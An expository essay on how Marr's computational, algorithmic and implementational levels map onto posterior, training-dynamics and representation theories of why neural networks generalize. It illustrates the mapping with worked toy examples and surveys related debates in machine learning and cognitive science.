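# Marr's levels of analysis applied to theories of neural network learning

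## Marr's three levels and three accounts of how networks learn

Marr's levels of analysis are three ways to describe a system that processes information, such as a brain, a pocket calculator or a computer program. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure that carry out the computation. The implementational level covers the physical form of both, such as neurons, transistors or metal wheels. David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the scheme for human vision but meant it to apply to any information-processing machine.

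Training a neural network is also a process of this kind, since it takes in data and produces a network. Researchers have at least three families of theory about why it works. One describes the result in terms of probability, another describes how the network changes during training, and a third describes the internal parts that form along the way. These theories may describe the same process at Marr's three levels, in which case all of them could be true together, although they can also be seen as rivals.

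### The cash register

Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, explains the levels with a cash register at a supermarket checkout. What the register does is add. Addition takes a pair of numbers to a single number, (3, 4) to 7, and its properties stay the same whatever notation anyone uses. That covers the "what". The "why" needs a separate argument, and Marr takes it from what shoppers expect of a bill:

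1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as buying the something.
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference to the total.
3. Splitting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile separately makes no difference either.
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund leaves the customer's spending at zero.

Mathematicians know these as the rules for zero, commutativity, associativity and inverses, and Marr writes that together they define addition. A register that multiplied prices would break the first rule. Strictly, the four rules do not single out addition, because a register that combined prices x and y into the cube root of x³ + y³ would also obey them, yet it would charge $1.26 for two one-dollar items. For prices in whole cents, also requiring that n one-cent items cost n cents leaves addition as the only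 possibility. As in this example, a computational-level theory has to name a function and give grounds for thinking that this function, and not some other, suits the task.

The register needs a way to represent numbers. Marr defines a representation as a formal system for making certain kinds of information explicit, together with a specification of how the system does so. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Arabic numerals make powers of ten explicit, so it is easy to see that 1,000 is a power of ten but harder to tell whether 4,096 is a power of two. Binary makes powers of two explicit instead, which leaves powers of ten harder to recognize.

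If the register uses decimal digits, it can add by the method taught in school, which starts at the right, adds column by column, and carries when a column exceeds 9. The method depends on the notation, since this kind of carrying has no meaning in Roman numerals. A single notation still allows different procedures, such as a faster one or one that tolerates small errors better.

The third level is the machinery that carries out the procedure. An old cash register uses gears and a newer one uses transistors, but both may follow the same column-by-column procedure, as may a child with a pencil. Marr's most extreme example is a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman built from Tinkertoys, a children's wooden construction set. It plays tic-tac-toe using a more or less standard algorithm that cannot lose.

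Marr's middle level is called the "algorithmic level" for short, but his own heading for it is "Representation and algorithm". At this level he asks how the system represents its input and output, and what procedure turns one into the other. He describes the three levels as coupled "but only loosely", which is why people hope that accounts at different levels need not conflict.

### The version with four levels

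Marr's scheme had four levels six years before *Vision* came out. In *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, Marr and Poggio (1976) separated, from top to bottom, the computation, the algorithm, the mechanisms and the hardware. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) gave adders, multipliers and memories as examples of mechanisms, and transistors, diodes, neurons and synapses as examples of hardware.

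Marr's example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. The mathematics is always the same, but an engineer with fast digital memory and multipliers will use the fast Fourier transform algorithm, while one with a laser and photographic plates will use a quite different optical algorithm.

Poggio later recalled that the three levels came out of long discussions with Marr in the spring of 1976. They started from three levels that Poggio and Werner Reichardt had used in a paper on the visual system of the fly: cells and circuits, algorithms, and the behavior of the organism. Marr insisted on replacing the top level, behavior, with computation. An accurate description of what a system does is therefore not enough for a computational-level theory in his sense.

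Marr's 1982 book has no separate level for mechanisms. This makes it hard to say whether an adder belongs to the algorithm or the hardware, and the same difficulty arises with a group of units in a neural network that does a recognizable job. In *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, Hamrick and Mohamed (2020) considered splitting the algorithmic level in two to match the 1976 version of the scheme, but kept three levels.

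### A network small enough to follow by hand

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, and those numbers are its weights. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, introduce machine learning by way of mangoes on a market stall. A buyer wants to predict whether a fruit is good from its softness, which runs from 0 (rock hard) to 1 (mushy), and its color, from 0 (dark green) to 1 (dark brown). A very small network for this has four weights:

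score = w₂ × w₁ × softness + w₄ × w₃ × color

A score of 1 means a good mango, and a score of 0 or less means a bad one. Practical networks have millions of weights or far more and apply a nonlinear step between the multiplications, but four weights are enough to show what the terms mean.

Training data are the examples the learning process uses to set the weights. Suppose the only training example is a fully soft, fully green mango that tasted good. Test data are examples that the buyer keeps out of training and uses afterwards to check the network, such as a hard brown mango. A network generalizes when it also gives right answers on data it did not train on.

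The loss is a number for how wrong the network is on the training data. If the score is 0.7 and the right answer is 1, the squared error is 0.09. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At each step it works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weights = old weights − η × (slope of the loss)

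The learning rate, η, sets the step size. If all four weights in the mango network start at 0.5, the soft green mango's score is 0.25, and the slope of the squared error with respect to w₁ is 2 × (0.25 − 1) × 0.5 = −0.75. With η = 0.1, w₁ and w₂ both move to 0.575, and the score rises to about 0.33. The color weights do not move, because this mango's color is 0, so they have no effect on its score. In practice, people mostly use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step.

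The learning process is the whole training run, which takes data and starting weights and returns a trained network. The trained network is a fixed system that takes a mango and gives a score. A level of analysis for the learning process need not be a level of analysis for the trained network.

Several functions fit the one training mango perfectly. The score could equal softness, softness plus color, or softness minus color. These functions give the hard brown mango scores of 0, 1 and −1. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one function to another when both fit the training data. It can be a restriction, as when the buyer never records color. It can also be a preference for some functions that doesn't rule out the others. Wilson (2025) calls this a soft inductive bias in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*.

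Probability gives one way to measure such a leaning. A prior is the probability of a function before any data arrive, and a posterior is its probability after the data have ruled out the functions that do not fit. We can assume that each weight of the mango network is −1, 0 or 1 and that all 81 combinations are equally likely. The parameter-function map assigns to each setting of the weights the function the network then computes, and some functions come from more settings than others. The function "softness" comes from 10 of the 81 settings, because a product of two such weights is 0 in five cases out of nine, while "softness plus color" and "softness minus color" come from 4 settings each. The priors are therefore 10/81, 4/81 and 4/81. Only these 18 settings fit the soft green mango, so the posteriors are 10/18, 4/18 and 4/18. The simplest of the three functions is the most probable, though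 nobody built in a preference for simplicity.

A network's hidden representation of an input is the set of intermediate values it computes between the input and the output. In the mango network, these values are w₁ × softness and w₃ × color. After the first step of training above, the soft green mango has the hidden representation (0.575, 0).

### Why training returns a function that generalizes

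As expected, one mango is too little data to settle the matter. More surprisingly, the data also fail to settle it for full-size networks and datasets. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained a network called Inception, with about 1.65 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Without the usual aids to generalization (random cropping and a penalty on large weights), it labeled every training image correctly and about 86 percent of the test images. With them, it labeled 89 percent of the test images correctly. When the researchers gave the training images random labels, the network again fitted all of them, but its test accuracy was about 10 percent, the same as guessing.

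A network that can fit random labels could also solve the real problem badly, by fitting the right labels on the training images and wrong labels on all the others. Zhang and colleagues also construct a two-layer network that can fit any labeling of n examples, each made up of d numbers, using only 2n + d weights. For all 60,000 photographs, with 3,072 color values each, that is 123,072 weights, less than a tenth of the number in Inception.

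The older answer from statistics does not help much. Statisticians can guarantee good generalization when a learner chooses from a simple class of functions, or when it trades some fit to the training data for simplicity. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, networks like Inception meet neither condition, so these guarantees do not apply to them. Assuming that training can reach only a small, simple part of what the network could express does not solve the problem, because training should then have failed on the random labels, and it did not.

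Countless settings of the weights bring the training loss to zero, but only some of them generalize. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) note in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that SGD routinely finds settings that do, for reasons that remain unclear. Something supplies an inductive bias that works well for photographs.

### Three accounts and a proposed place for each

Supporters of the posterior account hold that the functions networks learn follow a Bayesian posterior, at least approximately. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines the prior of a function as the probability that a network with random weights computes it, and the posterior as the same probability among networks that fit the training data. On this view, the inductive bias lies mainly in the parameter-function map, and the optimizer matters less. *Deep neural networks have an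 inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes the prior to the architecture.

The dynamics account uses the path the optimizer takes through the weights to explain what a network learns. If every weight in the mango network starts at 0.5, training ends with softness counting fully and color counting a quarter, because the color weights never move. If every weight starts at 0.1, color ends up counting one hundredth. Both networks fit the training data equally well, so the difference comes from their starting weights. The optimizer can also affect the order in which a network learns. In simple linear networks, according to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), gradient descent started from small weights learns the strongest patterns in the data first and the weaker ones later, while another update rule learns them all at once. Researchers in this area often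 call such effects the implicit bias of the optimizer. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want a physics of the training run and suggest calling it "learning mechanics".

The representation account explains learning by the features and circuits that form inside the network. A feature is, loosely, a variable that the network encodes in its intermediate values, such as whether a photograph contains an edge. A circuit is a structure through which successive layers combine features. Simon and colleagues note that the field has no agreed formal definition of descriptions in these terms. On this account, a network generalizes because training has built parts that detect real structure in the data. For example, a mango network trained from small initial weights has one working part, which passes softness through, and almost nothing for color.

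The proposal is to put the posterior account at the computational level, the dynamics account at the algorithmic level and the representation account at the implementational level. The posterior would then be what training computes, gradient descent would be the procedure that computes it, and features and circuits would be the form the result takes inside the network. The arrangement is attractive partly because it would end an argument. Pakman and colleagues, for instance, ask whether the main explanation is the implicit bias of SGD or the sheer volume of good weight settings.

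Others who have applied Marr's levels to neural networks assign different things to each level. In a footnote, Simon and colleagues draw a rough analogy that puts the mechanics of training at the bottom level and the study of features and circuits at the middle one. Hamrick and Mohamed analyze a program that learns to play Atari games and class its optimizer as implementation. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, agree with the proposal about circuits, though they describe trained models.

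| Level | The proposal | Simon and colleagues | Hamrick and Mohamed | Ku and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Posterior account | A model's capabilities, personality and goals | Choosing actions that maximize reward | The training objective and the ideal solution to it |
| Algorithmic | Dynamics account | Features and circuits | Q-learning, a rule for learning the value of actions | Representations and processes inferred from behavior |
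| Implementational | Representation account | Mechanics of the training run | Network architecture, optimizer and other components | Artificial neurons and circuits |

Hamrick and Mohamed expect readers to disagree with their placements and welcome this because arguing over levels exposes hidden assumptions. Some of the disagreement in the table comes from applying the levels to different things. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) applies them to the trained network and distinguishes this from earlier work that applied them to the learning process.

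The mango network shows why the choice between the first two placements matters. If we draw its starting weights at random from −1, 0 and 1, run gradient descent, and keep the runs that reach a perfect fit, color drops out in five out of nine of them. This exactly matches the posterior probability of 10/18, so here gradient descent looks like a procedure for sampling from the posterior. If we instead start every weight at 0.1, color drops out almost completely in every run. The optimizer and the data are the same in both cases, but the posterior computed earlier gives the wrong odds in the second.

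The proposal therefore requires more than a resemblance between three theories and three levels. The posterior account must explain why the posterior is the right thing to compute, as well as accurately describe which functions training produces. The dynamics account must describe a way of carrying out that same computation. The representation account must belong at the bottom level, even though Marr put representation in the middle.

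## The argument that accounts at different levels do not conflict

The case for keeping all three accounts of learning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The posterior, dynamics and representation accounts answer questions that belong to different levels.
2. Answers at different levels are compatible, because many algorithms can carry out the same computation and many devices can carry out the same algorithm.
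3. Evidence for one account is therefore no evidence against another.

The conclusion does not follow, because two particular accounts can contradict each other even if their levels are compatible in general. If the argument worked, almost nothing researchers might find out about optimizers could count against the posterior account, and discoveries about features and circuits could not count against the dynamics account.

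### One computation, many algorithms

The second premise rests on what philosophers call multiple realization. Pillow (2024), in *Cross Talk opposing view*, mostly criticizes Marr's levels but grants that they make sense for digital computers, and gives sorting as an example. Insertion sort takes the items in a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Quicksort picks one item, moves smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, and then repeats this on each side. Given the list 3, 1, 2, both return 1, 2, 3. Someone who learns that a program uses quicksort has no reason to doubt that it sorts.

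Insertion sort and quicksort do conflict as descriptions of the same program. If a list of 1,000 different numbers is already in order, insertion sort makes 999 comparisons, while a simple quicksort that always picks the first item as its pivot makes 499,500. Counting the comparisons would show which algorithm the program uses. Either count is consistent with the statement that the program sorts the list.

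Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, write that different explanations of the same phenomenon "can enhance, rather than exclude, one another". The sorting program is an example, since working out how long it will take requires knowing its steps, and knowing that it sorts can help someone see what those steps are for. But explanations at different levels do not always enhance one another.

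### The gap in the argument

Suppose one engineer thinks that a cash register adds, and another thinks that it works column by column but drops the carry. These claims conflict even though they are at different levels. Many algorithms perform addition, but one that drops the carry does not. For items at 17 and 25 cents, the first engineer expects a total of 42 and the second expects 32, so the receipt will show that at least one of them is wrong.

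A computational account specifies a function f, and an algorithmic account specifies an algorithm A. Let F(A) be the function that A computes. Both accounts can be true of the same machine only if F(A) = f. Multiple realization means that many algorithms satisfy this equation for a given f, although most algorithms do not.

Training works in much the same way, except that the starting weights and the order of the examples are usually random, so the same procedure can return different functions on different runs. A complete dynamics account would give the probability that training returns each function, P_train(f | data). The posterior account also gives a probability for each function, P_post(f | data). Both accounts can be true only if these probabilities are equal, or as close as the posterior account requires, and the fact that the accounts are at different levels does not guarantee this.

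Two accounts are rivals about a measurable quantity if they predict different values for it given the same network, data and training conditions. This definition applies whether or not the accounts are at the same level. If the accounts do not predict any of the same quantities, both may be true. If they predict the same value for a quantity, both may also be true, and one may describe how the other's computation is carried out. If the values differ, at least one account is wrong about that quantity, and a measurement can usually show which.

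In the mango network, a suitable quantity is the share of successful runs in which color ends up with almost no effect on the score. The posterior account predicts about 56 percent. The dynamics account predicts the same share when the starting weights are random draws from −1, 0 and 1, but 100 percent when every weight starts at 0.1. The two accounts therefore conflict about this quantity only in the second case, although their levels are the same in both.

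Matching the prior to the way training really starts, as a supporter of the posterior account might suggest, does not help here. If every weight starts at 0.1, the prior puts all its probability on a single function, 0.01 × softness + 0.01 × color. This function does not fit the soft green mango, so there is no posterior.

The posterior account is usually stated with the word "approximately", which makes the test harder to apply. If the account predicts 56 percent, a result of 60 percent might count as agreement, but a result of 100 percent surely would not. Without a stated tolerance, it is unclear how large a difference would count against the account.

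Accounts can also agree on every measurement so far and still disagree about the cause. Pakman and colleagues, for instance, ask whether SGD or the volume of good weight settings is the main explanation for generalization. The test can still apply if the accounts predict what happens when conditions change. For example, changing the starting weights of the mango network doesn't change the parameter-function map, so an account that relies on the map alone predicts that the network will learn the same thing. The jump from 56 to 100 percent counts against that account.

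The premise that each account has its own level also has problems, because philosophers disagree about what the computational level is. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) describe several interpretations. Many philosophers think this level only states the phenomenon, which the two levels below explain. The posterior account would then be compatible with the others, but only because it would be part of what needs explaining and would not itself explain generalization. Other philosophers treat computational and algorithmic theories as incomplete sketches of a mechanism, which a full description fills in. On this view, the posterior account would have to agree with the full description of training or be replaced by it.

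### Complementary theories in machine learning

Hamrick and Mohamed recommend Marr's levels as a remedy for debates in machine learning that keep repeating the same arguments. One example is the complaint that DQN, the program that learns to play Atari games, does not really know what a paddle or a ball is. This could be an objection to DQN's goal, which is to maximize the score and not to learn about objects, and the remedy would be to make finding objects part of the goal. It could also be an objection to DQN's neural network, which may encode the screen in a way that suits separate objects badly, and the remedy would be a different network. If one person is criticizing the goal and another is defending the network, they will not resolve their disagreement.

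Hamrick and Mohamed apply a similar argument to the long dispute between symbolic reasoning and deep learning. A program that looks for the shortest route through a set of cities can use a rule of thumb to guide its search, and that rule can be handwritten code or a neural network. They conclude that symbolic reasoning and deep learning already coexist in many systems, so the choice between them may be the wrong thing to argue about.

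Assigning accounts to different levels resolves a dispute when people are answering different questions without noticing, but not when they expect different results. Suppose someone edits a game that DQN has learned to play so that the paddle sits slightly higher on the screen. If one researcher expects DQN to keep playing well because it has learned about paddles, and another expects its score to collapse, their predictions conflict whichever levels they had in mind. Hamrick and Mohamed expect the levels to make discussions more productive, but they don't claim that theories at different levels cannot conflict.

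Biologists have used the levels to reconcile an almost identical set of theories. *Marr's three levels for embryonic development* (2025) is about how cells in an embryo form patterns. Some theories in this field treat this process as transmitting information as well as possible. Others are dynamical systems models of how cells become different types, and others describe networks of genes that regulate each other. The paper uses Marr's levels to present these approaches as complementary, and uses dynamical systems theory to formalize the algorithmic level. As in the proposal for neural networks, probabilistic theories are at the top level, dynamics in the middle and the parts at the bottom. The argument also has the same gap, because a theory of optimal information and a model of a particular gene network conflict if they imply different limits on how precisely a cell can detect its position.

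Simon and colleagues call the various perspectives on deep learning "essentially all complementary" because they think each one either aims at a mechanics of learning or would benefit from one, not because of multiple realization. For example, they accept from modern statistics that deep learning has an implicit bias toward simple functions that generalize well, and that the very large number of weights makes optimization easy. But in their view, only a close look at training can reveal how this bias arises and why simple gradient methods are enough. They also think that information theory, which treats learning as compression of the data into the weights or the hidden representations, still needs an account of how the architecture and the training process carry out the compression.

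This ties the accounts together more tightly than Marr's loose coupling does. If researchers worked out the mechanics of training and found no bias toward simple functions, the statistical answer would be wrong. Similarly, Simon and colleagues hope that learning mechanics will make the assumptions behind the study of features and circuits precise and, where necessary, challenge them. One such assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's intermediate values. Another is that each feature is active on only a small fraction of inputs. So "complementary" here means that the fields can help each other, including by showing that an assumption is false.

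LawrenceC reviewed the paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and doubted its stronger claims. A few days later LawrenceC partly relented in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, which says that research on very wide networks has made cumulative progress and produced predictions confirmed in practice. But according to the post, a theory that would explain why SGD on large networks generalizes, why particular architectures work and which features a network learns is still "far from established". Simon and colleagues need roughly this kind of theory to complete the statistical and information-theoretic perspectives, so for now the complementarity depends partly on future work.

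The same post describes two theories of wide networks that conflict less than they seem to. For a network with N hidden units, the neural tangent kernel theory scales the output by 1/√N. Each weight then moves by only about 1/√N during training, or 1/100 for a network with 10,000 units, and the hidden representations hardly change. Mean-field theory scales the output by 1/N instead. The weights then move by an amount that does not shrink as the network grows, and the network learns features. Both theories describe the dynamics of training, and each can be correct for the networks it assumes. They conflict when people use them to describe ordinary networks. LawrenceC considers the tangent kernel a poor description of these, partly because networks of ordinary width can outperform their tangent kernels. Knowing whether two theories are at the same level is therefore not enough to tell whether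 they conflict.

In the comments, one reader suggests that singular learning theory has already explained why SGD generalizes. The theory is a mathematical account of Bayesian learning for models in which many weight settings give the same function. The reader argues that simpler functions take up more of the space of weights, so SGD finds them first. Others reply that the theory describes Bayesian learning, which is a different process from SGD. One defender of the theory agrees that there is a gap, but expects the posterior probabilities of different regions to determine the statistics of SGD's path "to a significant degree". Both a posterior account and a dynamics account could predict how often SGD visits each region, so assigning the two accounts to different levels would not settle whether the defender is right.

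### Connectionism as mere implementation

Psychologists had a similar argument in the 1980s. In *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) proposed a model of memory with many simple units that excite and inhibit each other through adjustable connections. A distributed system like this has no separate place for each memory, because many memories share the same connections. Theories that explain the mind with networks of simple units are called connectionist.

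The British psychologist Donald Broadbent replied with *A question of levels* (1985). According to Rumelhart and McClelland's response, *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent* (1985), he conceded that memory is probably distributed but thought this mattered only at the implementational level. He argued that psychological theory deals with the computational level, so psychological evidence was irrelevant to their case. Rumelhart and McClelland disagreed on both points. They placed their model at neither of these levels but at a third, which in Marr's scheme must be the algorithmic level.

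A small distributed memory shows why psychological evidence is relevant. Suppose items have features, and storing an item adds 0.5 to the weight of each of its features. The strength of a memory is the sum of the weights of its features. Item A has features 1 and 2, and item B has features 2 and 3. After the memory stores A, the strength of A is 1. After it stores B as well, feature 2 has a weight of 1 and the strength of A is 1.5. In a memory with a separate slot for each item, the strength of A would have stayed at 1. Experimenters can test whether learning one thing changes people's memory of another, so psychological evidence could help distinguish the two kinds of memory even if Broadbent had been right about the level.

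Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a different case against connectionism in 1988. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) explains the argument, which begins with the fact that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A system that combines symbols according to rules has this ability by construction. Traditional neural networks do not, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that they were not viable models of the mind. A network that did have the ability might simply implement a symbolic system, and then it would be no alternative to a symbolic theory.

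Some critics replied that specialized networks could be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had claimed, and others that people are less systematic. Both replies are about behavior, so researchers can test them without deciding which level a network belongs to. Even if networks merely implement symbolic systems, they are irrelevant to psychology only if the way a mind implements its symbols has no effect on what people do, such as which mistakes they make.

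Griffiths and colleagues propose that symbolic and neural network accounts are compatible because they apply at different levels. Symbolic systems such as logic and grammar describe the problems that people and machines have to solve, at the computational level, while neural networks describe how they come close to solving them, at the algorithmic level. Part of the evidence is that networks can now do much of what critics thought they could not. For instance, about 67 percent of the sentences that the language model GPT-2 produced had a syntactic structure not found in its training data. Networks still fall short in some respects, since changes in capitalization or spelling can alter a model's behavior in unexpected ways.

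Whether the accounts can be reconciled also depends on evidence about people. In some experiments, people use rules of thumb that depart from strict symbolic rules. Networks trained on many related tasks, a method known as meta-learning, match the variety of human answers better than purely symbolic models do. Symbolic and network models therefore conflict as accounts of the process behind people's answers, and the evidence from these tasks favors networks, though symbols can still describe the problem being solved.

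Marr's levels helped settle one point in these disputes, that a network's success at a task does not refute a symbolic description of the task. They did not settle which level networks belong to. Broadbent placed distributed memory at the implementational level, while Rumelhart and McClelland placed it at the algorithmic level, as Griffiths and colleagues do with modern networks. The levels also could not show whether people's behavior closely follows symbolic rules, which requires experiments.

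### Lengyel and Pillow on whether the levels are useful

Theorists can also switch levels to avoid evidence against their theories. *The myth of the Bayesian brain* makes this criticism of those who hold that the brain works by Bayesian inference. It argues that they use the computational level to justify abstract goals without committing to details, and often skip or only sketch the algorithmic level. It calls Marr's framework a "rhetorical escape hatch" in this literature. Supporters of the posterior account could do the same by counting a close match between trained networks and the posterior as evidence for their theory and dismissing a poor match as a detail of the optimizer. To prevent this, they would have to specify, before anyone takes measurements, which quantity they will compare and how large a mismatch they will accept.

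In September 2019, at a symposium on Marr's legacy, the neuroscientists Máté Lengyel and Jonathan Pillow debated whether the levels are useful. The *Journal of Physiology* published their arguments in 2024. In *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, Lengyel still finds the levels valuable nearly 40 years after Marr's book. In *Towards a Computational Model of Reality*, Mueller and Palmer describe Lengyel's approach as pluralistic and say it builds on Marr's original insight.

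Pillow once revered the levels, but now thinks they are less useful than people hoped. One of his complaints is that Marr favored the computational level and wanted researchers to start there. This has worked for some easy problems, such as locating a sound. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right one. In 1948 Lloyd Jeffress proposed that the brain compares the arrival times using delay lines, long before there was experimental evidence for such circuits. But starting with the computation worked badly for recognizing objects, where Marr's own algorithms were dead ends and systems that learn from large datasets overtook them. This is a good reason to doubt Marr's advice about where to begin, but whether accounts at different levels can all be true does not depend on the order in which people discover them.

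Pillow also objects to separating the levels, because a neural network's architecture and training rule are often fundamental to what it can compute. An engineer, by contrast, can choose a sorting algorithm and then choose a computer to run it on. This weakens the analogy with sorting, since changing the training rule may change which function the network learns, while insertion sort and quicksort produce the same sorted list.

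Pillow's remaining objection is that the levels are an arbitrary way to classify research. His example is recurrent neural networks, which feed their own earlier activity back in as input. Neuroscientists often use them as models of the brain. He thinks someone could plausibly put them at any of the three levels, depending on how they frame the problem. This challenges the premise that each account of learning has its own level. If reframing an account can move it to another level without changing any of its predictions, its level cannot be what makes it compatible with other accounts.

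Pillow prefers to distinguish descriptive models, which capture the statistical structure of data, from normative models, which are meant to show what would be optimal for some objective. This distinction fits the posterior account because a match between the posterior and the functions that networks learn is a descriptive result, while Marr's computational level also requires a normative one.

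## The Bayesian posterior as a computational-level theory

A computational-level theory should explain what a system computes and why. The posterior account does well at specifying what is computed, because its formula gives a definite probability for every function a network could learn. It is harder to explain why this is computed, since these probabilities depend on how the network turns weights into functions as well as on the task.

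### The formula

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimate the prior P(f) of a small network by drawing many weight settings from a fixed distribution, such as a bell curve for each weight, and counting the share that the parameter-function map takes to f. A training set S then changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

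P(f | S) = P(S | f) × P(f) / P(S)

The likelihood, P(S | f), is 1 if f gives the right label for every example in S and 0 otherwise. The marginal likelihood, P(S), is the share of random weight settings that fit all of S.

Suppose we draw 1,000 weight settings and 100 of them fit the training data. Of these, 80 compute one function, 15 compute another and 5 compute a third. The priors are 0.08, 0.015 and 0.005, and P(S) is their sum, 0.1. Dividing each prior by 0.1 gives posteriors of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The first function is 16 times as probable as the third both before and after seeing the data. The data rule out functions that don't fit but do not change the odds among the rest, so any preference among functions that fit must come from the prior.

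In real networks the priors are far more unequal. Valle Pérez and Louis's group studied a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single output that is also 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions. After sampling up to ten billion weight settings, Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that P(f) varies by about 39 orders of magnitude. The most probable functions were all simple, in the sense that a compression program could shorten their list of 128 outputs a great deal. This agrees with a bound from information theory:

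P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the approximate length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants for the network. If a is 1, each extra bit of description halves the upper bound on the function's probability. Complex functions and some simple ones can have probabilities well below this bound.

### An ideal, a description or a procedure

The claim that training computes the posterior has at least three readings. As a norm, it means the posterior is the ideal solution to the learning problem, whether or not any network reaches it. As a description, it means that if people train a network many times from random starting weights, the share of runs that return f is close to P(f | S). As a process, it means the machine carries out Bayesian inference: some part of the machine represents the prior, and some procedure combines that prior with the data.

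Different evidence bears on each reading. If 1,000 training runs returned the three functions 798, 153 and 49 times, this would support the description. It would not show that the machine performs inference, because a program that draws random weights and discards those that do not fit would produce similar counts without representing a prior. If the counts were 500, 300 and 200, the description would be wrong, but the norm could still be correct, just as addition is still the right way to total a bill when a cashier makes mistakes. Ku and colleagues, who use Bayesian models of language models, similarly think such a model can be useful even when a system only roughly approximates it, and that the deviations show which behavior needs explaining at other levels.

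Read as a claim about process, the posterior account belongs at Marr's algorithmic level, because it concerns representations and steps. A computational-level theory must both describe what the network computes and explain why that is the right thing to compute. The explanation alone is not a theory of any particular machine, because addition would be the right function for a supermarket cash register even if the one on the counter multiplied. Most of the evidence for the posterior account concerns what networks compute, so whether it counts as a computational-level theory depends on whether someone can also justify the posterior as the right thing to compute.

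### A reason to compute this posterior

Marr justified a cash register's use of addition by what shoppers expect of a bill, without looking inside the register. A similar argument for the posterior would start from the tasks that learners face. It could easily justify Bayes' rule, because if the prior matches how often each function is the true one, no other way of using the data gives better predictions on average. However, the prior in the posterior account depends on how many weight settings produce each function, and those counts need not match how often each kind of task occurs.

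In the example with three functions, suppose the most common function predicts that the next mango is good and the other two predict that it is bad. The posterior gives "good" a probability of 80 percent. This is accurate if each function is true as often as its share of the weight settings. But if the function with the fewest weight settings is true in 80 percent of such cases, and the others in 10 percent each, then "good" is right only one time in ten, even though the network and the calculation are the same.

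Valle Pérez and colleagues give another reason to favor the posterior, based on a theorem from a branch of statistics called PAC-Bayes theory. The theorem guarantees a limit on the average error of a learner that picks functions at random from some distribution. The limit gets looser as this distribution moves away from the prior. Among distributions that include only functions that fit the data, the posterior moves the least. In the example its distance from the prior is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.30, while a learner that always picked the most common function would be at ln(1/0.08), or about 2.53. For the posterior, the guarantee is

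−ln(1 − error) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2n/δ)] / (n − 1)

where n is the number of training examples and the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 64 examples and δ = 0.05, the error is at most about 29 percent if one random network in a million fits the data. If only one in 2⁶⁴ does, the limit is 56 percent, which is worse than tossing a coin.

This is a reason to sample from the posterior once someone has chosen a prior, but not a reason to choose a prior that counts weight settings, because the theorem holds for any prior fixed before the data arrive. For the guarantee to apply to real training, the description must also be true, and Valle Pérez and colleagues assume informally that SGD samples the weight settings with zero training error "close to uniformly".

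The missing premise is that the tasks people give to networks usually have simple solutions. Valle Pérez and colleagues think there are many reasons to believe this. Mingard and colleagues go further and suggest that, since networks succeed on so many scientific problems, their inductive biases must reflect something deep about the structure of nature. This may well be true, but they infer the match between networks and nature from the networks' success, so the match cannot also explain that success without independent evidence that the tasks are simple.

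Mingard and colleagues also mention a possible link to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Its optimality might provide a norm that is not derived from neural networks. Someone would still have to show that a real network's prior is close enough to the ideal one for the same justification to apply.

### Changing the prior while keeping the task

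Mingard and colleagues tested the role of the prior by changing it while keeping the task fixed. They used the same kind of function, with seven binary inputs and one binary output, and a network with ten layers of 40 units. Because the network uses the tanh nonlinearity, its prior is sensitive to σ, the spread of the random weights. The network is strongly biased toward simple functions at σ = 1 and less so at σ = 8. They estimated each prior from 100 million random weight settings.

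They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, starting from 1,000 random settings, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, so a learner that picked one at random would do no better than chance on the test inputs. The networks with σ = 1 generalized much better than those with σ = 8 when the target function was simple. The difference shrank as the target became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets.

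Even in the network with σ = 8, the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. This does not make the network likely to produce a simple function, because complex functions are so numerous. About 2^K functions have a description K bits long. If each has a probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.9K), functions with K = 120 are together 1,024 times as likely as functions with K = 20. A fairly small change in the bias can therefore greatly change what a network learns.

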